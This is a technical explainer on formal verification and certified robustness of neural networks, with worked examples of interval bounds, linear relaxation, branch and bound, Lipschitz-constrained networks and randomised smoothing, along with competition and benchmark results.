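ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network classifies the readings as "obstacle" if the score is positive and "clear" otherwise, so the score is the margin. Readings of 0.6 and 0.4 give h1 = 0.2, h2 = 0.5 and a score of 0.4, so the classification is "obstacle".

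If each reading may be wrong by up to 0.15, x1 can be anything from 0.45 to 0.75, and x2 anything from 0.25 to 0.55. At the four corners of this square, the score is 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. These scores don't prove that the score is positive throughout the square, because a ReLU network can have its lowest score inside the square rather than at a corner. If the input were an image, there would also be far too many corners to check.

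### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation calculates a range for every unit, one layer at a time. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it takes the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. For the highest value, it uses the opposite ends. For a ReLU, it applies the function to both ends of the range.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
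|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 | 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 |
| h1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 − 0.5 | 0.45 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.75 + 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.8 |
| h2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| score | 0 + 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.0 |

The lower bound is −0.1, so the method does not prove stability. But no pair of readings within the ranges produces that score. For h1 to be 0, x2 must be at least as large as x1, and therefore at least 0.45, but for h2 to be 0.2, x2 must be 0.25. Interval bounds treat the two units as if each had its own separate inputs, and the resulting error can grow with every layer of a deep network. They are fast to compute, taking only about twice as much computation as running the network.

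### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation preserves the connection between the units by expressing each one in terms of the inputs. This is easy for h2. The input to its ReLU is always between 0.2 and 0.8, so h2 is exactly x1 + x2 − 0.5. The ReLU in h1 is undecided, because its input ranges from −0.1 to 0.5 and may have either sign. The method therefore encloses it between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u,

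αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Replacing h1 with its lower line gives

score ≥ α(x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − 0.3 = (1 + α)x1 + (1 − α)x2 − 0.8

The right-hand side is smallest when both readings are at their low ends, 0.45 and 0.25, where it equals −0.1 + 0.2α. A slope of 0 gives a bound of −0.1 again, so the proof fails, while a slope of 1 gives a bound of 0.1, which proves that the answer stays "obstacle". The steeper line works because the −x2 in h1 cancels the +x2 in h2, leaving 2x1 − 0.8.

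A slope of 0 is sometimes better. If z ranged from −0.5 to 0.1, the slope-1 line would go down to −0.5, although a ReLU's output is never negative. CROWN, a 2018 method, typically uses slope 1 when u is larger than −l and slope 0 otherwise. It works backward from the score through the layers, replacing ReLUs with lines until only the inputs remain. It needs the upper line when a unit has a negative weight in the next layer, because a higher value of that unit then lowers the score.

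α-CROWN, one of CROWN's successors, adjusts the slopes step by step to raise the final bound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* as part of α,β-CROWN, the program that won that year's competition. Even with the best slopes, a straight line cannot follow the bend in a ReLU, so the bound usually remains somewhat below the true minimum.

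### Complete verification

A verifier can remove the remaining gap by considering the two cases of each undecided ReLU separately. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and the score is 2x1 − 0.8, which is at least 0.1. If x1 is smaller than x2, then h1 = 0 and the score is x1 + x2 − 0.8. Both readings are then at least 0.45, so the score is at least 0.1. The exact minimum is therefore 0.1.

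The second case relies on the condition x1 < x2. Without it, x2 could be 0.25 and the bound would drop back to −0.1. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a method for building such conditions into the lines. Since x1 − x2 is negative in this case, adding β(x1 − x2) with a positive β lowers the score, so the sum is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the sum is 2x1 − 0.8, and the bound is 0.1.

The methods also differ in the largest error they can certify in this example.

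| Method | Lower bound for errors up to 0.15 | Errors it can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.1 | below 0.1 |
| Linear relaxation, slope 0 | −0.1 | up to 0.1 |
| Linear relaxation, slope 1 | 0.1 | below 0.2 |
| Splitting into cases | 0.1 | below 0.2 |

No method could certify an error of 0.2, because lowering x1 to 0.4 brings the score to zero.

With 30 undecided ReLUs, there are over a billion combinations of cases. Branch and bound avoids checking most of them. It calculates a quick bound for the whole set of inputs and splits the set only if that bound doesn't prove the answer stable. It does the same for each part until it has proved every part or found an input that changes the answer. When a network has few inputs, the verifier can also split their ranges. In the example, interval bounds alone are enough once the range of x2 is split into three.

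| Range of x2 | Lowest h1 | Lowest h2 | Lower bound on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.325 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| 0.325 to 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.025 |
| 0.4 to 0.55 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Two older kinds of general-purpose solver can also do the splitting. A mixed-integer solver minimises a quantity subject to linear inequalities, in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. For h1, with z = x1 − x2 and a variable d that is 1 when the unit is active, the inequalities are

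h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ z, h1 ≤ 0.5d, h1 ≤ z + 0.1(1 − d)

h1 must equal z when d = 1 and 0 when d = 0. The constants 0.5 and 0.1 come from the range of z, so tighter bounds on the hidden units make the problem easier to solve.

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines logic with arithmetic to search for readings within the allowed ranges that give a score of zero or less. It sets undecided units to active or inactive and checks whether any such readings fit that combination. If no combination fits, the answer is stable. NeuralSAT, a verifier of this type, also records combinations that led to a contradiction so that it does not try them again.

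All these methods can be slow on some networks, and there is a theoretical reason for this. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof uses the fact that a network can represent a logic puzzle. If a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "a or b or not c" has the value

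1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

which is 0 only when a and b are false and c is true. Extra units can rule out values between 0 and 1, because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at the two ends of that range. A complete verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a method that does this. Individual puzzles may still be easy. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four programs solved them all.

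### Training networks that are easier to verify

Ordinary training often produces networks with loose bounds and many undecided ReLUs. Certified training includes the bounds in the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare this with adversarial training, which searches for a damaging perturbation of each training picture and trains on the perturbed picture. The search may miss the worst perturbation, so adversarial training can underestimate the worst-case loss. Certified training uses lower bounds on the margins, so it can overestimate the worst-case loss but not underestimate it.

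Wherever both hidden units of the small network are active, its score is 2x1 − 0.8. A network with a single hidden unit, ReLU(2x1 − 0.5) − 0.3, gives the same score there, and its interval bound is exactly 0.1. When large contributions from two units cancel, the interval bounds loosen and the certified loss rises, so training on that loss discourages such weights. This restriction makes proofs easier but rules out some networks that would have been more accurate.

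Melis and colleagues report that training with bounds from linear relaxation consistently gives worse results, even though these bounds are tighter. They cite earlier work that attributes the difference to sudden jumps in the loss, which make it harder to optimise. The best current methods use interval bounds and combine certified training with adversarial training. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, while SABR calculates interval bounds for only a small box around the most damaging perturbation it finds. These mixed losses may underestimate the worst case, but the certificates remain valid because a separate verifier checks the trained network.

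Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six networks with MTL-IBP and submitted them as a benchmark. Ladner and colleagues give the following results for the four that classify CIFAR-10 pictures. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per picture.

| ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Pictures not settled in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
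| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

A radius of 2/255 lets every colour value change by up to two grey levels, and a radius of 8/255 by up to eight. Kaulen calls these networks state of the art, though Melis and colleagues say the same of their own method. At 2/255, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide network could still be more robust. If all the unsettled pictures were stable, the wide network would reach about 75% and the standard one about 73%.

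Certified networks are much less accurate on clean pictures, especially at the larger radius. Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained and tested with mild noise, was 95.5% accurate. The networks certified for 8/255 misclassify more than 40% of unperturbed pictures, which is far too many for a safety-critical system.

Progress at this radius has also been slow. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists a certified accuracy of 35.3% for plain interval training, almost the same as the standard network's 35.5%. Clean accuracy has improved more, from 48.9% to 57.2%. At 2/255, the best earlier network listed in the paper had 79.8% clean and 62.7% certified accuracy, and the standard network improves both by more than three percentage points.

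Part of the apparent progress may come from better tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that many published methods could do substantially better with different settings. After tuning all methods the same way, they concluded that recent advances were much smaller than claimed, especially at larger radii. No method was best throughout. SABR generally did better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certificates.

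### What current verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, runs every program on rented cloud computers that cost the same. In 2026, thirteen programs took part. The main track had 3,373 queries, each consisting of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

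The table gives the best result for some of the networks. For the vision transformers, it gives the result of α,β-CROWN.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 350 s | 45 | 17 | 0 |
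| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

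The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every query about VGG-16, the largest network, but some of these queries allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet more than a third of their queries remained unsolved at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. Transformers multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input, and these operations are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. On Kaulen's networks, which he trained for verification, the best program solved only 38 of 60 queries, but he had deliberately included many that took a long time to solve or that α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve.

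The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks are also unrepresentative, because the α,β-CROWN team, which supplied the networks, left out pictures that CROWN alone could certify. Ordinary pictures would therefore include a higher share of easy cases. The benefit of splitting is clearer on ACAS Xu, where SuperSimple, an entry that uses linear relaxation without splitting, proved 54 of the 139 properties.

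For the traffic signs, no program proved any answer stable. α,β-CROWN found a perturbation that changed the answer in 36 of the 45 queries, which covered three networks and five perturbation sizes. These networks round their weights to +1 or −1 to reduce computation, so the result may not apply to other traffic-sign classifiers.

Verifiers can contain mistakes. ACT, a program from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 queries in the transformer benchmark, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's creators had removed the pictures for which they could find a counterexample, so the other programs would probably not expose a wrongly reported proof. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples deliberately made hard to find. NeuralSAT had eight results marked wrong on it, and even α,β-CROWN had one. Rounding in computer arithmetic is one possible source of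 such errors. Ladner and colleagues name independently checkable proofs as a long-term goal for verifiers.

Speed also limits where engineers can use these methods. A camera may supply 30 images a second, while proving that one answer is stable can take minutes. Brau and colleagues consider complete verification impossible in real time for networks of useful size, and even the faster relaxation methods too slow. Developers can verify answers on test images in advance, but new images from the road need their own proofs. Networks with limited sensitivity avoid this problem because their certificates require only one run of the network.

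### Aircraft collision avoidance

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can check whole ranges of situations in advance instead of one recorded input at a time. The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of 45 such networks, each with 300 hidden units. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and calculates a score for each of five manoeuvres, such as a strong left turn or no turn. It recommends the manoeuvre with the lowest score.

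Each property describes a range of situations and what the network must or must not do in them. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. When researchers first tried to verify the properties, queries took seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all the queries within the limit of 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds.

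Not all 47 counterexamples indicate danger, because some properties only concern how the network ranks its options. Each one still gives the developer an exact situation in which the network does not behave as expected. To allow for sensor error, the developer can widen each range by the largest possible error before running the verifier. If the property still holds, a wrong measurement within that limit cannot produce the forbidden advice. However, such a proof covers only one decision at a time. In the closed-loop study described earlier, noise of 0.63% was enough to cause a failure over several steps.

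Collins Aerospace supplied the networks that use a series of sensor readings to estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some queries directly test the effect of sensor error by letting 2 to 16 readings vary by 5 to 40%. Seven programs answered all 62 queries.

### A parking agent under lidar noise

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used Marabou, a verifier that combines SMT with linear programming, to check a network that parks a simulated Audi. The network had learned by trial and error and reached its parking space in about 96% of attempts. Its inputs are 305 lidar distances, 61 from each of the last five frames, and some signals from the vehicle. Its outputs control the throttle, brake, steering and reverse gear.

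The researchers took one observation from each of three successful parking attempts with other cars nearby. For each, they defined two dangerous combinations of outputs, such as accelerating hard while steering sharply left. Using Marabou, they confirmed that the network produced none of these six combinations without noise. They then added random noise to the lidar readings and repeated each check 1,000 times at every noise level. In one case, the network produced the dangerous combination in 11% of the runs with Gaussian noise.

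Above a certain noise level, the network kept the car stationary more often, and in most cases the share of dangerous actions fell again. Stopping is sensible while parking, since the system can then ask the driver to take over. But nobody had trained the network to stop when noise was high, and the threshold varied from case to case. In the example with the 11% failure rate, the threshold was a noise level of 0.6 on inputs that range from −1 to 1, which is far more noise than a working lidar should produce.

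These results are weaker than the use of a verifier suggests, because each check covered one fixed set of readings, for which running the network would have given the same answer. The 1,000 repetitions therefore estimate how often random noise causes a dangerous action, but they don't prove that noise below some level never does. To prove that, the researchers would have to give Marabou a range for every lidar distance, as in the example with the two proximity sensors. They leave this to future work, and with 305 uncertain distances it would be much harder than verifying ACAS Xu, which has five inputs.

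## Networks built with limited sensitivity

If a network's scores cannot change faster than a known rate, that rate and the margin at any input give the certified radius directly, so no verifier is needed.

### From margin to radius

The Lipschitz constant of a network's scores F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. If both lengths are ℓ2 norms, a perturbation of length r moves the list of scores by a distance of at most Lr.

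To change the answer, a perturbation has to bring a rival class level with the winner. Suppose the winning score falls by a and the runner-up's score rises by b. The margin then shrinks by a + b, and the scores move by a distance of at least √(a² + b²). For a given distance, a + b is largest when a and b are equal. A distance of Lr allows both to be Lr/√2, so the margin can shrink by at most √2·Lr. The answer cannot change as long as this is less than the margin, which gives

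radius = margin / (√2·L)

With a margin of 0.6 and L = 1, the radius is 0.42. At worst, a perturbation of that length could lower the winning score by 0.3 and raise the runner-up's by 0.3. Dividing the margin by L alone would give 0.6, which is too large to be safe.

The √2 disappears when a network has a single score and picks the class by its sign. The linear classifier in the first section had a score of 1.1 and a Lipschitz constant of 5, the length of its weight vector, so its radius was 1.1/5 = 0.22. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the theorem for general ℓp norms. For the ℓ∞ norm, the divisor is 2L, because every score can change by the full Lr at the same time.

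### Why each layer has a constant of 1

Apart from attention layers, all the standard layers of a neural network have a Lipschitz constant. Computing the constant of a whole network exactly is NP-hard (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020, *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*), but multiplying the constants of its layers gives a quick upper bound. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1.

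The product is usually far too high, because it is accurate only when every layer's input lies in the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. The product of their constants is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. For ten such pairs in a row, the product is over a million, and a margin of 0.6 would give a radius of less than a millionth.

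Two equally accurate networks can have very different bounds on their sensitivity to input changes. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained two simple networks to about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network with restricted weights had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the other, so the same margin would give the second network a certified radius about 500 times smaller. The restricted network also stayed more accurate under stronger attacks.

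Ordinary networks can also actually be highly sensitive. In the earlier comparison by Brau and colleagues, the ResNet-56's margin fell from 10.2 to zero at an average rate of 146 per unit of distance. A margin can fall by at most √2 times the network's Lipschitz constant per unit of distance, so the ResNet-56's constant must be at least 103. For the network with a constant of 1, a margin of only 0.34 was enough to certify a radius of about 0.24.

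If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, however deep it is. But layers that shrink their input also meet this limit, and ten layers that each halve their input would make all differences between inputs about a thousand times smaller, leaving tiny margins. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. They often replace ReLU, which erases negative values, with a function such as MinMax, which sorts values in pairs and keeps them all.

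The limit of 1 is a convention, since multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. The limit also allows complicated decision boundaries, because the distance to any boundary between two classes (counted as negative on one side) is a function with a constant of 1. A network that computed this distance exactly would give the largest possible certificates. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that some networks of this kind can approximate any function with a constant of 1 and a single output, though they know of no proof for several outputs. These proofs do not guarantee that training will find a good approximation.

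### Three ways to enforce the limit

The oldest of the three methods adds a penalty to the training loss. For a weight matrix W, the penalty is

(β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal. Because training also has to reduce the classification loss, W usually ends up close to orthogonal but not exactly so. Its constant may then be slightly above 1, and a certificate that assumes exactly 1 would be wrong.

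Parameterisation guarantees the limit by computing W from another matrix, θ, which training can change freely. One such formula is the Cayley transform:

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = θ − θᵀ

If θ has the rows (1.3, 0.7) and (0.2, −2), then A has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). This W is a rotation that turns the vector (3, 4) into (−1.4, 4.8), and both vectors have length 5. Any other θ would also give an orthogonal matrix. The formula makes training slower, but after training the developer can compute W once and store it. Convolutions, which slide a small filter across a picture, are harder to handle, and some methods for them require extra computation every time the network runs.

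The third method, manifold optimisation, keeps W orthogonal throughout training. An ordinary training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient from W, which generally leaves W no longer orthogonal. Manifold optimisation first removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices, then multiplies W by a small rotation. The result is orthogonal because the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal.

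Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with manifold optimisation. Computing the rotations exactly is slow, so they approximated them with the first few terms of a series, which is accurate enough when the steps are small. After every pass through the training data, they replaced each W with the nearest orthogonal matrix to stop the remaining errors from building up.

Brau and colleagues know of no manifold method that works directly on convolution filters, and LipNeXt avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that, if pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge, a filter applied to a single channel preserves length only if it shifts the picture, with or without a change of sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, a sixteenth of the total in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its clean accuracy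 on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could no longer combine information from neighbouring pixels.

### Training for larger margins

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can be certified from the start, but its certified radii may be close to zero. An ordinary network can increase its margins by scaling up its weights, whereas a network with a fixed constant has to move the decision boundary away from the training images. A loss that mainly rewards correct answers does little to move it.

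The simplest remedy is a hinge loss. To certify a radius ε, the margin has to exceed √2·Lε, and the loss is the amount by which it falls short:

loss = max(0, √2·Lε − margin)

Here the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so it is negative for a wrong answer. For a target radius of 0.5 and L = 1, the margin must reach 0.71. A correctly classified picture with a margin of 0.6 still adds 0.11 to the loss, so training keeps pushing the boundary away from it.

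Other losses apply the same idea more selectively. One version subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before computing the usual loss, which trains the network to give that class a larger lead. GloRo adds an extra class, "not robust", whose score is the runner-up's plus √2·Lε. If the extra class does not have the highest score, the answer is certified at radius ε. EMMA adjusts the offset to the rival classes whose scores are close, and logit annealing puts less weight on pictures whose margins are already large enough.

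Training for a larger radius usually lowers clean accuracy. AOL, a network from 2022, has a higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt at the largest radius in the next table, but it misclassifies about 28% of unperturbed pictures. The developer has to choose a target radius before training, which requires an estimate of the sensor's error.

### LipNeXt and its predecessors

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier networks on CIFAR-10. All the networks in this table used only the original training pictures.

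| Network | Year | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 2022 | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 2023 | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
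| LipNeXt, small | 2026 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, large | 2026 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

LipNeXt certifies only 0.6 percentage points more images than a BRONet of about the same size at a radius of 36/255, but 3.4 points more at 108/255. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size improves its results at the smallest radius but worsens them at the two larger ones.

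Adding generated images to the training data made a bigger difference, raising the large LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%. BRONet reached 78.3% with generated images and about a quarter as many parameters. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters achieved the best results in the paper, with a clean accuracy of 92.7% and a certified accuracy of 81.7%.

These figures use a different norm from those for Kaulen's networks in the previous section, so the two sets are not directly comparable. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by two grey levels gives an error with an ℓ2 norm of 111/255. A verifier certified 66.0% of pictures against all errors of up to two grey levels per value, while the large LipNeXt, trained without generated pictures, certified 43.3% at an ℓ2 norm of 108/255. The verifier therefore gives the better guarantee for small errors on every pixel,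 but it takes up to 1,000 seconds per picture.

On ImageNet, the best LipNeXt has two billion parameters and a clean accuracy of 57.0%, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 is 41.2%, while BRONet's is 37.6%. With generated pictures, however, BRONet reaches 40.7% with only 86 million parameters, which removes most of LipNeXt's lead. For a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt of the same size, which has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. The earlier LiResNet had 18.8% clean and 14.2% certified accuracy, but with only 51 million parameters.

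### Attention layers

Each attention layer of a transformer replaces the list of numbers for each patch of a picture with a weighted average over all patches. The weights depend on how well the patches match, measured by the dot products of their transformed numbers. A perturbation therefore changes both the values in the average and the weights.

Kim and colleagues proved that such a layer has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A simplified case with one number per patch shows why. Suppose one patch has the value 0 and, of the many others, half have the value 10 and half −10. The first patch matches all the others equally well, so its output is their average, 0. If its value rises to 0.01, the weights shift towards the positive patches and the output rises to about 1. If the other values are 100 and −100, the same change raises the output to about 76. The amplification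 grows without limit as the other values move further apart, so no single constant covers all inputs.

The values in a real picture are limited, so a Lipschitz constant exists for real inputs, but it depends on the range of those values and may be too large to be useful. Kim and colleagues propose replacing the dot products with squared distances. Their version has a Lipschitz constant if each layer uses the same weights for both sides of the comparison, but *LipsFormer* (2023) describes this restriction as harmful to performance. The proven limit on the constant also grows with the number of patches. *LipsFormer* compares patches by the angle between their vectors, which gives a constant without requiring shared weights.

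Such changes have not yet led to strong certificates. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) lists CertViT, a transformer with distance-based attention, at 75.1% clean but only 33.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. The paper's own network replaces attention with shifts and reaches 71.8% clean and 63.2% certified accuracy. With generated training images, its certified accuracy is 65.2%, compared with 78.1% for a version of LiResNet of the same size. The best transformer-style network in this comparison therefore has no attention, and its certified accuracy is still well below that of the best convolutional networks.

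Larger transformers have the same difficulty. Newhouse and colleagues trained language models with 145 million parameters and a modified form of attention. With a Lipschitz constant below 10, the model predicted 21% of the next word fragments correctly, while an unrestricted model predicted 39.4%. To match that accuracy, they had to let the upper limit on the constant rise to 10^264. A limit that large is useless for a certificate, though the true sensitivity is probably far lower, because the values inside the model stayed small on the text they checked.

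This is a problem for perception systems, many of which use transformers. A developer who wants Lipschitz certificates may have to replace a network that performs well under noise in tests, as the vision transformer in *HOLE* did, with a less accurate one whose robustness can be proved.

### A radius for every frame

The main practical advantage of a network with a known Lipschitz constant L is speed. One forward pass produces the scores, and one subtraction and one division turn them into a certified radius. A system can therefore check every answer before acting on it, and the check is valid as long as the program has not underestimated L.

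Suppose a camera's error never exceeds an ℓ2 norm of 0.2 and the network's Lipschitz constant is 1. A frame with a margin of 0.6 has a certified radius of 0.42, so the camera's error can't change the answer. A frame with a margin of 0.1 has a radius of only 0.07, which is smaller than the possible error, so the system could wait for the next frame, consult another sensor or slow down. A small radius doesn't prove that the answer is unstable, however, and random noise of that size would rarely point in the worst direction.

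A system that rejected every uncertified answer would also discard many correct ones. Even at a radius of 36/255, it would reject more than a quarter of the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt's correct answers on ImageNet and about 12% of the best CIFAR-10 network's.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to networks that assign a class to every pixel, such as "road" or "pedestrian". Each pixel has its own radius, but all pixels share the same perturbation. A perturbation of length ε can change several pixels at once only if the squares of their radii add up to no more than ε². If four pixels have radii of 0.06, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.3, a perturbation of length 0.1 can change at most two of them, because the squares of the three smallest add up to 0.0136 and ε² is only 0.01. The program sorts the pixels by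 radius and counts how many fit within the limit. This count requires no true labels while the system is running, because it only measures how many pixels keep their current class.

On street scenes of 1024 × 1024 pixels, the network produced its answer and the certificate in about 0.1 seconds. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, it guaranteed that an average of 81.8% of pixels would remain correctly classified. Randomised smoothing of an ordinary network guaranteed slightly more, 83.1%, but took about 62 seconds per image. At a radius of 0.17, the gap was wider, with smoothing guaranteeing 84.8% and the network 77.3%.

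A radius of 0.1 is very small for a picture of this size. It allows a single colour value to change by about 25 grey levels, but if the error is spread evenly over all 3.1 million values, each can change by only 0.014 grey levels. Massena and colleagues measured the time on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor much more powerful than most embedded computers. Even on that processor, 0.1 seconds is too long to keep up with a camera that takes 30 frames a second.

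Another test used a network that marks polyps, growths in the bowel, in endoscope pictures. The network needs about 0.05 seconds per picture, fast enough to assist a surgeon during an examination. At a radius of 0.1, the certificate only guarantees that the network misses no more than 61% of the polyp pixels, and at 0.3 no more than 87%. The true worst case may be much better, because the calculation allows for changes in the scores that no real perturbation could produce.

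## Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify a network of any size or design, because it only needs to run the network, not analyse it. The network, called the base classifier, classifies many noisy copies of the input, and each answer counts as a vote. A small perturbation of the input changes the votes only slightly, so a large enough lead guarantees that the winning class stays the same. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how large a perturbation a given lead can withstand.

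### The algorithm

1. Make 100 copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Run the base classifier on each copy and call the most common class A.
2. Run the base classifier on n new noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound pA on the probability that a noisy copy is classified as A.
4. If pA is above one half, output A and a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

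The second step needs new copies because reusing the first ones would overstate the lead of a class that won the first vote partly by luck. The third step uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way to bound a proportion. At 99.9% confidence, pA is the probability at which A would get at least the observed number of votes only 0.1% of the time.

If pB is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up, the certified radius in the ℓ2 norm is

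radius = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function, as before. Most programs estimate only pA and assume that all other votes go to a single rival. Then pB = 1 − pA, and the formula becomes

radius = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels. A change within this radius could alter one colour value by up to 82 grey levels, or every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by up to 0.2 grey levels.

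The one-sided formula ignores the runner-up's actual share of the votes, so it can give a much smaller radius than the full formula. If A gets 60% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the one-sided formula gives a radius of 0.06, compared with 0.19 for the full formula. But the full formula requires a bound for every rival, and the usual correction divides the permitted error among all the classes, such as the thousand in ImageNet. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces the effective number of classes to between three and five, which tightens the bounds without extra runs of the network.

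### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and a perturbation moves the whole cloud. Class A keeps its majority if more than half of the moved cloud lies in the region that the base classifier assigns to A. The algorithm establishes only that this region contains at least a share pA of the original cloud.

Of all the regions that contain that share of the cloud, the worst for A is the one that leaves out the points farthest along in the direction the cloud moves. The move makes those points more likely by the largest factor, so leaving them out loses A the most votes. The boundary of this region is a flat surface at right angles to the perturbation, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the input. In the example, a perturbation of 0.1 in that direction would lower A's share from 90% to 81%, one of 0.2 to 68%, and one of 0.32 to 50%.

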